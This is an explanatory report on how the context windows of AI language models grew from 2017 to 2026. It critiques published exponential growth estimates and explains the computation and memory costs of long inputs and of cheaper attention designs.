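# Growth in the processing capacity of AI language models and what it means for their usefulness

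## Tokens, context windows and the meanings of capacity

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. In 2020 the limit for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. By 2026 several developers offered models that accept a million tokens or more, enough for several novels.

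Many researchers and companies describe this growth as exponential, meaning that the limit multiplies by some constant factor each year. That description easily leads to a forecast that models will soon take in whole codebases or years of records at once and become correspondingly more useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes input lengths "growing exponentially" from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then one million and ten million. Its example is a novel of 560,000 words, which takes a person about 60 hours to read and a model minutes to process. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) mentions a hope for "life-long context", with no fixed limit.

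The boldest claims come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth in context windows at 30-fold a year and argues that very long inputs could let a model learn on the job by keeping months of its own work in its context. Epoch AI argues that even a fraction of that growth rate would bring large changes very soon, provided that long inputs become affordable and models stop losing track of their input well before the context window is full.

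### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the string "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token for ordinary English, but the ratio differs in other languages.

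Tokenizers differ in how much text they fit into a given number of tokens, which matters for anyone comparing limits across years. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page for a model of September 2026, equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words. Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4.7 used an older tokenizer that fitted about 750,000 words into a million tokens, so the same advertised limit can now hold about a quarter less English. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic warned customers that the same input could turn into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens with the new tokenizer. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, tested one text and got 7,335 tokens with the new tokenizer and 5,039 with the old one, a ratio of 1.46.

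A model's context window is the largest number of tokens that its developer says it accepts in one request. The user's question is often a small part of what fills the window, because the application may add standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents and search results. The answer usually has to fit as well. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a small model with a window of 8,192 tokens. If 1,500 are reserved for the answer, the input can be at most 6,692. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the count also includes the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

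The same model can have different context windows depending on how it is accessed. Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens through Anthropic's programming interface, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 for the same model in chat.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, and the facts and skills stored there are available in every later conversation. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory. The context window holds only the current request, and its text is gone once the request is over unless the application stores it and sends it again.

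Google's *Long context* reports that researchers gave a Gemini model a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. With all of this in its input and no retraining, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Cases like this are the best argument for the optimistic claim, because a longer input did a job that would otherwise have required training.

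### How a model reads its input

The operation that connects one token with another is attention. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, which produces a score for each of them. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then blends the values in proportion to those weights. In the sentence "The dog chased the balloon until it burst", a model that handles "it" well would put much of the weight on "balloon". In symbols,

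Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights.

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens, so going from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 means about four times as many scores, as Raschka points out. The attention weights still sum to one, so a longer input spreads the same total across more tokens. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives this as one reason why models find information less accurately in longer inputs. It also gives another reason, which is that training text contains many more short passages than long ones, so models are trained less on connections between distant tokens. Neither reason proves that accuracy must fall at any particular length.

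*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes the two stages of answering a request, usually called prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it writes the rest one token at a time, computing each from the input and the tokens it has already written. If a lawyer submits 200,000 tokens of contracts and gets back a 300-token answer, the model has done one prefill over the contracts and 299 decode steps. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

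### Familiar sizes

The sizes below are rough. Most are based on rules of thumb that Epoch AI uses (four-thirds of a token per word, ten tokens per line of code) and on its estimates of a working day.

| Material | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* (75,000 words) | 100,000 |
| A novel of 560,000 words | 750,000 |
| One hour of screen recording, two frames a second | 1.8 million |
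| A codebase of one million lines | 10–20 million |
| A year of reading, 30,000 tokens a day | 11 million |
| The same year, with the reader's thoughts written out | 35 million |

The codebase estimate is a range because sources differ on how many tokens a line of code takes. Google says that a million tokens hold 50,000 lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens a line, while Epoch AI's figure is 10. The lower figure may be more accurate for most projects, since real code has many short lines.

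A window of one million tokens can hold almost any single book, but only about half an hour of screen recording. The codebases and years of records in the optimistic forecast run to about ten million tokens or more.

### Four things that "capacity" can mean

Much of the confusion about whether capacity is growing exponentially comes from using one word for four quantities.

The **advertised window** is the developer's published limit on how many tokens the software will accept in one request. Raschka notes that an engineer can sometimes extend this limit by changing a setting or by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, but that the model may then run on long inputs without using them well.

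The **usable length** is the input length up to which a model stays above a stated accuracy on a stated task. The figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the accuracy and the task. A model might find one odd sentence in 500,000 tokens but fail to reconcile two contracts totalling 50,000. Epoch AI uses a threshold of 80% accuracy on two tests; a higher threshold or a harder test gives a shorter length for the same model.

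The **total text processed** is the number of tokens that all deployed systems handle in a day or a month. It depends on how many people use them, how often software calls them and how long each request is. It can grow quickly even when every request is short. A chat application typically resends the entire conversation at every turn, so ten exchanges of 1,000 tokens each add up to about 55,000 processed tokens, although the longest request and its answer total only 10,000.

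The **length of work completed** is the size of job a model can finish, which researchers usually express as the time a skilled person would need for it. A job can generate more tokens than the context window holds, as Anthropic describes for coding and research jobs lasting up to several hours. When the window is nearly full, the system replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there.

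A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings of capacity can differ. An insurance company uses a model to answer questions about claim files, and it switches to a version with a context window ten times as large.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised window | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Usable length, at 80% correct answers about a file | 60,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |
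| Total text processed | 3 million tokens a day | 3 million tokens a day |
| Longest job completed half the time | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The usable length has not changed because the new version had no better training in connecting distant pages of a file. Total text is the same because the staff still send 500 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each. Jobs of more than an hour still fail because, as before, the model misreads a policy clause early on and builds on the mistake, with plenty of room left in its context window.

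The upgrade would have helped immediately if the old version had been accurate right up to its limit and the files had been longer than 100,000 tokens, because the window would then have been what limited the work. Finding out whether this describes real users requires evidence beyond the advertised window size.

The other quantities can also rise while the context window stays the same size. If the company had the model read every incoming email, the total text it processes might increase fivefold. Or the developer could release a version that makes fewer early mistakes, which might extend the longest job it can complete from an hour to a day.

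### What exponential growth means

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The formula is

C(t) = C₀ · e^(λt),

where C₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years, e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the growth rate. After one year the quantity has multiplied by e^λ, so an annual factor g corresponds to λ = ln g. The doubling time is the T for which e^(λT) = 2, that is, T = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 / λ.

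Taking logarithms gives ln C(t) = ln C₀ + λt, a straight line with slope λ. Analysts therefore plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, and look for a straight line.

*The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) reports that context windows grew at a rate of λ = 0.59 per year from 2017 to 2026, starting from 512 tokens. At that rate, they grow by a factor of e^0.59 ≈ 1.8, or 80%, each year and double every 0.693 / 0.59 ≈ 1.17 years, or 14 months.

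The 14-month doubling time does not match the data in Eliav's own table. At that rate (λ = 0.59), 512 tokens would grow to about 104,000 in nine years, but the table gives 2 million for 2026, about nineteen times more. Growing from 512 to 2 million in nine years requires λ ≈ 0.92, a doubling time of nine months. An ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of all ten yearly values in the table has an even steeper slope of about 1.05, which means doubling every eight months.

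The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate used. A context window of one million tokens would take about six years at 80% growth a year to reach 35 million tokens, the equivalent of a year's reading and thinking, but less than thirteen months if it grew 30-fold a year.

Such rates are easy to get wrong when the record is short. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* reports that context lengths among openly available models rose from 2,000 to 2 million tokens between April 2023 and February 2024. That thousandfold rise in ten months is equivalent to a factor of nearly 4,000 a year. The calculation is correct, but it is based on a period of unusually fast growth.

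A longer run of points may not reveal the shape of the curve either. Many things grow along an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. While the quantity is below a tenth of the ceiling, the standard S-curve (the logistic) is at most about 10% below the exponential with the same early growth. That gap is too small to see in data on window sizes, which can differ by a factor of ten or more between models released in the same month.

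The forecasts, however, diverge quickly. Suppose context windows have reached 100,000 tokens after growing about tenfold a year, and have an unknown ceiling of one million. Two years later, the exponential predicts 11 million tokens, while the S-curve has reached about 920,000. On the logarithmic plot, a straight line would have fitted the early points very well in both cases. To tell the curves apart, an analyst needs later points or an independent reason, such as cost, to expect a ceiling.

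## The record of advertised context windows, 2017 to 2026

The advertised window is the best documented of the four kinds of capacity because developers publish a figure for each model. Among OpenAI's models, it rose about 2,000-fold between GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Yet the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic accept only about half as many tokens as Google offered in May 2024.

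| Date | Model | Developer | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 512 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1,024 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2,048 |
| July 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | 4,096 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | Anthropic | 9,000 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | OpenAI | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | 100,000 |
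| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 128,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1,000,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, extended | Google | 2,000,000 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1,000,000 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 1,000,000 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 200,000 |
| By December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 400,000 |
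| February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | xAI | 2,000,000 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1,050,000 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 |

Most entries up to March 2026 appear in Eliav's chronology. The entries for the long version of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and the two-million-token Gemini come from Epoch AI's dataset of 123 models. Eliav gives ChatGPT 4,096 tokens at launch and dates an 8,192-token version to early 2023, but the journalist Kai Williams, in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), gives 8,192 at launch. Any growth rate that starts from ChatGPT depends on which figure is used.

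Not all of the 2026 figures come directly from the developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a context window of one million tokens for that model, and Anthropic gives the same figure for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes that model as the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, but the figure for its context window comes from a cloud provider's catalogue, as EconoTimes reported in November 2026. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from Lassfolk's copy of the limits on Microsoft's Azure service.

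OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a third-party listing, gives the same number for the new model. In both cases, a user can submit at most 922,000 tokens, and the other 128,000 are for the answer.

### Slow doubling, a jump and a plateau

The record context window grew eightfold in about four and a half years from GPT-1 to ChatGPT, or 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 18 months. It then grew 488-fold, from 4,096 tokens to two million, in the 18 months between ChatGPT's launch and Google's extension of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a rate of about 65-fold a year. Three-quarters of the growth from 512 tokens to two million, measured on a logarithmic scale, happened in those 18 months.

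After that, the leading developers stopped enlarging their context windows. Google went back to a maximum of one million tokens, as Williams noted at the end of 2025. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but GPT-5.2 accepted only 400,000. According to Lassfolk's figures, GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, still accepted 400,000 tokens, and OpenAI returned to a million in March with GPT-5.4, which accepted 1,050,000.

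Anthropic's standard context window stayed at 200,000 tokens from the release of Claude 2.1 in November 2023 until 2026. In 2025, the company let some customers test a million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4, and the million-token window became generally available in March 2026. According to *Context Drought*, by the AI newsletter and podcast Latent Space, Anthropic made a million tokens the default for its higher-priced subscriptions and dropped the extra charge for long inputs. Dating Anthropic's million-token window from the first test version rather than the general release puts it months earlier.

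The Chinese models with freely downloadable weights had shorter windows. In Epoch AI's data, which end in June 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models accept about 130,000 tokens. In March 2026, Latent Space described OmniCoder-9B, a small coding model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with a window of 262,144 tokens that users can extend past a million. Alibaba had offered a million-token window with Qwen Turbo in November 2024, so the shorter windows of its other models were probably a choice rather than a technical limit.

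Like Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 has a context window that depends on the product. Anthropic gives it a million tokens in its programming tool Claude Code, 500,000 in ordinary chat and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, a product for office tasks. In Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 has a nominal window of a million tokens, but the software summarizes the conversation once it reaches 500,000.

OpenAI does something similar in its programming tool, Codex. A later Epoch AI study of response times found that Codex with the GPT-5.6 models summarizes the session history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the models accept 1.05 million. According to Lassfolk's figures, 272,000 was also the maximum input for GPT-5.3-Codex. So a programmer who kept the default settings in mid-2026 worked with roughly the same amount of text as before the window grew.

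Claude Fable 5.1 has the same advertised context window as Claude Opus 4.6, but it can take in about a quarter less English text because Anthropic changed the tokenizer.

### Models with much larger windows

A few developers have advertised far more than two million tokens.

| Date | Model | Developer | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini | Magic | 100,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 10,000,000 |
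| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | Subquadratic | 4,000,000 |

Advertised context windows are strong evidence of how much text engineers can make a model accept, but weaker evidence of what a user can do with that much text. Epoch AI estimated that Llama 4 Scout stayed above 80% accuracy on two long-input tests only up to about 460 tokens, less than a page.

The newest model, Savant, comes from Subquadratic, a company that builds its models around sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) markets it to customers who want to load whole codebases, document collections and long agent histories. The optimistic forecasts describe the same uses. Four million tokens would hold a codebase of 200,000 to 400,000 lines.

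The outliers also run in the wrong direction for exponential growth. The largest is the oldest, and each later one is smaller.

### Three estimates of the growth rate

The published estimates differ enormously, even though all three describe the same technology over overlapping years.

| Estimate | Models used | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Ten longest windows at each release date | May 2023 to June 2025 | 30-fold | 2.4 months |
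| Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation* | OpenAI's models | 2018 to 2023 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| Eliav | One leading model a year | 2017 to 2026 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |

Epoch AI took window sizes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and kept every model whose window was among the ten longest when it was released. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date. The slope corresponds to 30-fold growth a year. The R² is 0.76, so release date accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the logarithms.

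Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in the slope by repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the models, and 90% of the resulting rates lay between 10-fold and 50-fold. That interval accounts for chance variation in which models appeared in those two years, but not for the possibility that growth would change afterwards.

Refitting the line to the 38 models that Epoch AI marks as among the ten longest gives growth of about 26-fold a year, with the same R², so the published figure of 30 looks rounded. The first ten models in the dataset qualify automatically because fewer than ten models came before them. Llama 2 therefore counts as a frontier model with 4,000 tokens, even though Claude 2 had appeared a week earlier with 100,000. Leaving out the first ten models makes the slope slightly steeper, about 33-fold a year, so including them does not inflate the growth rate.

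The rule has a more serious effect on recent models. By February 2025 the dataset contained ten models with windows of a million tokens or more, so a new model with a window of just a million no longer qualified. The calculation excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 for this reason, along with all 24 entries dated after Llama 4 Scout. If developers settle at a million tokens, the rule will exclude the models that would show this.

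The start date affects the estimated growth rate more than anything else. A fit that begins with the dataset's first million-token model, in May 2024, uses 13 of the 38 models and gives 3.4-fold growth a year. Excluding Llama 4 Scout from that fit lowers the rate to 1.3-fold. The samples are small, so the exact values aren't very reliable, but they show that Epoch AI's slope comes mostly from the jump in context windows between late 2023 and mid-2024.

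Rickard, a blogger, compared only OpenAI's models, whose context windows grew from 512 tokens for GPT-1 to 128,000 for the latest version of GPT-4, and wrote that the window had doubled every year on average. Rickard then proposed an equivalent of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the proposed law, context windows also double every two years, which is half the pace Rickard had just reported.

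Neither pace matches the listed figures, which rose 250-fold between June 2018 and November 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. Growth was uneven: the window grew only 1.6-fold a year until ChatGPT, then 31-fold in the year between ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo.

Eliav's series is the longest, but its published λ of 0.59 is too low for the data in the paper's table. The table's endpoints imply a λ of about 0.92, which is outside the paper's 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.67.

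One possible explanation is that the line covers only the early years. An ordinary least-squares fit to the rows for 2017 to 2022, using 8,192 tokens for 2022, gives a λ of 0.594. Those rows end just before the first 100,000-token window. The match may be a coincidence, because Eliav says the fit uses nine annual observations.

Two other numbers in the paper need correcting. Eliav puts the average increase from 2017 to 2026 at about 150 million tokens a year, but two million tokens divided by nine years is about 222,000. The series also begins with 512 tokens for the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models. The paper that introduced the transformer uses 512 as the width of the model's internal vectors and gives no limit on the input. Starting instead from GPT-1, which did have a 512-token window, raises the endpoint λ to about 1.03, or a doubling every eight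 months.

Eliav also chose each year's leading model by hand. The 2025 row lists GPT-4.1, with one million tokens, although the paper's chronology includes Llama 4 Scout, with ten million, in the same month.

### Comparing the window with human reading

Eliav used the series to compare models with people. The human measure is an "effective context span", meaning the amount of text that a reader takes in with reliable comprehension before leaving a document:

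span = reading time in seconds × 5.28 tokens per second × comprehension factor.

The reading speed of 238 words a minute is the average from a review of 190 studies. For 2004, Eliav assumes 1,515 seconds of reading and a factor of 2.0, because readers with few interruptions go back over difficult passages. This gives a human span of about 16,000 tokens. For 2026, Eliav assumes 284 seconds and a factor of 1.2, which gives about 1,800 tokens. Grok 4.20's two-million-token window is 1,111 times the 2026 span, and a million-token window is 556 times.

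Most of the human decline comes from the assumptions. The underlying measurements, by the psychologist Gloria Mark and colleagues, show that the time office workers looked at one screen before switching fell from 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 seconds between 2016 and 2020. Mark regards the later figure as a new stable level. Eliav acknowledges that the reading times and comprehension factors are modelling estimates, and reports that the ratio stays above 600 when the comprehension factor varies.

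Eliav's more important caveat is that the comparison sets a machine's maximum against a human average. A typical request is much shorter than two million tokens, and people can read far more than 1,800 tokens when they want to. Someone who finishes a 560,000-word novel has read about 750,000 tokens, three-quarters of the window of a current flagship model. That reader will have forgotten much of it, but a model's accuracy also falls over long inputs. The ratio of 1,111 is therefore a poor measure of how much more a model can take in than a determined person can.

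### The trend after June 2025

Epoch AI's data end in June 2025, so the 18 months since then are a fair test of the trend. Google and OpenAI both offered context windows of a million tokens that month. The table projects growth from that size to December 2026 at each published rate.

| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Window predicted for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Eliav | 2.4 million |
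| 2-fold | Rickard | 2.8 million |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 32 million |
| 30-fold | Epoch AI, central estimate | 164 million |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 354 million |

GPT-6.2 Astra accepts 1.05 million tokens. The central estimate is more than 150 times that, and the low end of the interval is 30 times that. The error would be even larger if the projection had started from the fitted line instead of from a million tokens. The line was at about six million tokens in June 2025, because Llama 4 Scout and the two-million-token Gemini models had pulled it up, and it would have reached nearly 800 million by now.

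The result is less uniform developer by developer.

| Developer | Window in spring 2025 | Latest dated window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,000,000 (GPT-4.1) | 1,050,000 (November 2026) | 1.05-fold |
| Google | 1,000,000 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1,000,000 (December 2025) | none |
| Anthropic | 200,000 (Claude Opus 4) | 1,000,000 (November 2026) | 5-fold |
| xAI | 130,000 (Grok-3) | 2,000,000 (February 2026) | 15-fold |

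The Google figure predates Gemini 4. xAI's window grew at a pace of about 25-fold a year over the roughly ten months from Grok-3 to Grok 4.20, so one developer kept up with Epoch AI's trend for a while. Anthropic's window grew about threefold a year. But both companies began well below a million tokens and were catching up with a level that Google had reached in early 2024. That kind of growth ends once they have caught up, unless a developer raises the maximum.

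OpenAI could appear in the table as another follower. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1, with a context window of a million tokens, and two days later o3, a stronger reasoning model with a window of 200,000. If o3 was the flagship that spring, OpenAI's window has since grown fivefold, a rate of nearly threefold a year.

The size of the "frontier" window therefore depends on which models are counted. In June 2025 the longest window available anywhere was ten million tokens, the longest from OpenAI or Google was one million, and flagship models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 had 200,000. The ten-million-token record has not been exceeded since, but the window of flagship models has grown fivefold, to one million.

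Adding nine flagships to Epoch AI's fit also lowers the estimated growth from 26-fold to about fivefold a year. These models, which either came out after the data ended or failed the selection rule, are Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, the three Fable models and GPT-6.2 Astra. A straight line fits the larger sample poorly because the sample covers both a steep rise and a long flat stretch, and growth was not close to fivefold a year in either.

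OpenAI's models alone show how much depends on the first point. Each rate below ends with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

| Starting model | Date | Window (tokens) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 512 | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2,048 | 2.6-fold |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4,096 | 4.0-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 2.0-fold |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 1.03-fold |

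Rickard's rule of doubling every year fits the GPT-4 Turbo row surprisingly well. Starting from 128,000 tokens in November 2023, it gives 1,024,000 in November 2026, within 3% of the real figure. Growth was uneven, though. OpenAI's largest window rose to a million tokens in 2025, and by April of that year it was already far ahead of the rule. The next generation of models had 400,000, and then the largest window returned to just over a million.

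The main developers' windows have not grown 30-fold a year since mid-2025, which rules out any forecast that depended on that pace. At that rate, a window of about 35 million tokens, large enough for a year of someone's reading and thinking, should have arrived by the summer of 2026. Still, a flat stretch of two and a half years does not prove there is a permanent ceiling. Windows also stood still between Codex in July 2021 and ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the steepest rise on record.

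### Forecasts of longer windows and of none

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a town hall meeting that context windows would become 100 times longer, according to Latent Space. That would take them from a million tokens to 100 million. Latent Space mentions no deadline, so the forecast is hard to judge. Growth on that scale would take 16 months at Epoch AI's central rate, between six and seven years if windows double every year, and nearly eight years at Eliav's published rate. OpenAI's maximum context window has grown by 5% since April 2025.

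At the end of 2025, in Understanding AI, Williams gave an 80% chance that the context windows of frontier models would stay around one million tokens through 2026. His reasons were that longer inputs strain the transformer design, and that shorter inputs cost less and work just as well for most tasks. He allowed that some specialized coding models might have longer windows.

With less than a month of the year left, the million-token level has held at OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok 4.20, at two million, is the main exception among the larger developers. Williams was less accurate in also expecting the windows of general-purpose models to stay about the same over the year. When he wrote, GPT-5.2 accepted 400,000 tokens and Anthropic's default was 200,000, so both companies' standard windows grew severalfold in 2026. His main forecast still holds because they grew towards the ceiling he had described.

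In March 2026 the host of Latent Space, who writes as swyx, predicted that context windows would "not meaningfully go higher than 1M in the next 2 years". swyx cited a shortage of memory chips, which hold the KV cache while a model runs. On the podcast, swyx suggested that a million tokens might be the limit for five or ten years. The guest, Doug O'Laughlin, thought that was probably right, though he expected memory supply to grow eventually.

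The two also imagined that providers would ration context, perhaps giving free users a thousand tokens and charging a very high price for a million. Prices have not followed that pattern so far. Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge for long inputs, and OpenAI charges double the normal input price beyond 272,000 tokens.

Nine months into the two-year bet, swyx has probably lost if any commercial model counts, but the bet is still open if it covers only the leading developers. SubQ Savant, which has a window of four million tokens, went on sale on December 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are still at about a million. Grok 4.20 had already reached two million tokens a month before swyx made the bet, so a doubling presumably did not count as "meaningfully" higher.

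## What long inputs cost in computation, memory and time

Whether context windows stay near a million tokens depends partly on the cost of serving longer requests. The provider pays for computation while the model reads the input and for memory while it writes the answer, and these costs grow differently with length. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is a convenient example because Meta has published its design. It has 70 billion parameters, a context window of 131,072 tokens, and 80 layers, which are stages of processing that each token passes through in order.

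### Reading the input

During prefill, a model with full attention compares each token with every token before it. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million tokens. Each layer runs several copies of the attention operation side by side, called heads, and every head makes that many comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers.

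Attention is only part of the work. Each token also passes through the model's parameters, at about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations per token however long the input is. Comparing a token with one earlier token and blending in its value takes about 2.6 million operations across all the heads and layers. A token has half the input before it on average, so the total for n tokens is roughly

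operations ≈ 140 billion × n + 1.3 million × n².

Attention takes as much computation as everything else combined at about 107,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, it is less than a tenth of the total, and a user would hardly notice that it grows with the square of the input's length. At a million tokens, attention takes about nine times as much computation as everything else. Making the input ten times as long, from 100,000 tokens to a million, takes more than 50 times as much computation.

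A widely used program called FlashAttention computes exactly the same result without storing the whole grid of scores, which saves memory and time. It still makes every comparison, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length.

### Writing the answer

During decode, the model rereads the whole KV cache for each new token, and the cache takes up a lot of memory. Raschka lists what the size depends on: the length of the text, the number of layers, the number of key-value heads, the number of requests running together and the precision of the stored numbers. For one request, each token takes up

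2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Llama 3.1 70B has 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and it usually runs with 2 bytes per number. The result is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB a token. That is roughly 80,000 times as much memory as the text itself needs.

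| Tokens in one request | KV cache | Requests that fit on one server |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.7 GB | 186 |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 11 |
| 1 million (hypothetical) | 328 GB | 1 |
| 10 million (hypothetical) | 3,280 GB | 0 |

The last column is based on a server with eight 80 GB Nvidia H100 chips, with 140 GB of the total memory set aside for the parameters. One customer with a million tokens would use as much memory as about 120 customers with short conversations.

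Reading the cache also takes time. The eight chips can together read about 27 TB a second, so 328 GB would add at least 12 milliseconds to every new token, compared with about 5 milliseconds for reading the parameters. Providers save money by running many requests together, because they can read the parameters once for all of them. But each request has its own cache, so this saving shrinks as inputs get longer.

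These figures already include the memory saving from grouped-query attention, a design in which eight of Llama 3.1's query heads share each KV head. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times as large, or 344 GB at 131,072 tokens. With sharing, storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the cache but could reduce accuracy.

### Cheaper forms of attention

With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, such as 4,096. Doubling the input then only doubles the computation, and the cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used this method in its gpt-oss models. Information can still travel further than the window, because the tokens a layer attends to already carry information that the layer below gathered from earlier tokens. But if a detail on page 3 becomes relevant only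 on page 300, the layers may not have passed it along, and the model then cannot retrieve it.

Sparse attention lets each token attend to a small selection of earlier tokens from anywhere in the input. In one common version, a small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the model runs normal attention only on the tokens with the highest scores. The rough scoring still covers every pair of tokens, so it takes less computation than full attention but still grows with the square of the input length. The whole cache has to stay in memory, since any token might be needed later. The main risk is that the indexer ranks a relevant passage too low.

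The indexer itself can take a lot of computation. Latent Space reported on IndexCache, a method that reuses an indexer's choices across several layers. On an experimental model with 30 billion parameters and 200,000 tokens of context, removing three-quarters of the indexers made prefill 1.82 times as fast and decode 1.48 times as fast. On GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, the overall speedup was about 1.2-fold, with no loss of quality.

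Linear attention gets rid of the growing cache altogether. In its simplest form, it leaves out the softmax, so a token's output is the sum of (q·k)v over the earlier tokens, where q is its query and k and v are their keys and values. The model can calculate this sum from a running table S, which it updates once per token:

S ← S + kvᵀ, output = Sᵀq.

The table stays the same size however much text the model reads. With a head dimension of 128, it holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the cached keys and values of just 64 tokens. Information from later tokens shares that space with information from earlier ones, so individual details become hard to recover. Newer versions can erase or overwrite old entries, which helps but does not make the table larger.

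Many recent models are therefore hybrids. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter. This lets a model read an input twice as long for the same amount of attention work, but the work in the full-attention layers still grows with the square of the input's length. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention.

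The table applies the cache formula to imaginary versions of Llama 3.1 70B with a million tokens of input.

| Design | Cache stored | Cache read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 328 GB | 328 GB |
| Sparse, selecting 2,048 tokens | 328 GB | 0.7 GB, plus the indexer's search |
| Hybrid, three linear layers to one full | 82 GB | 82 GB |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens in every layer | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
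| Linear attention in every layer | 0.02 GB | 0.02 GB |

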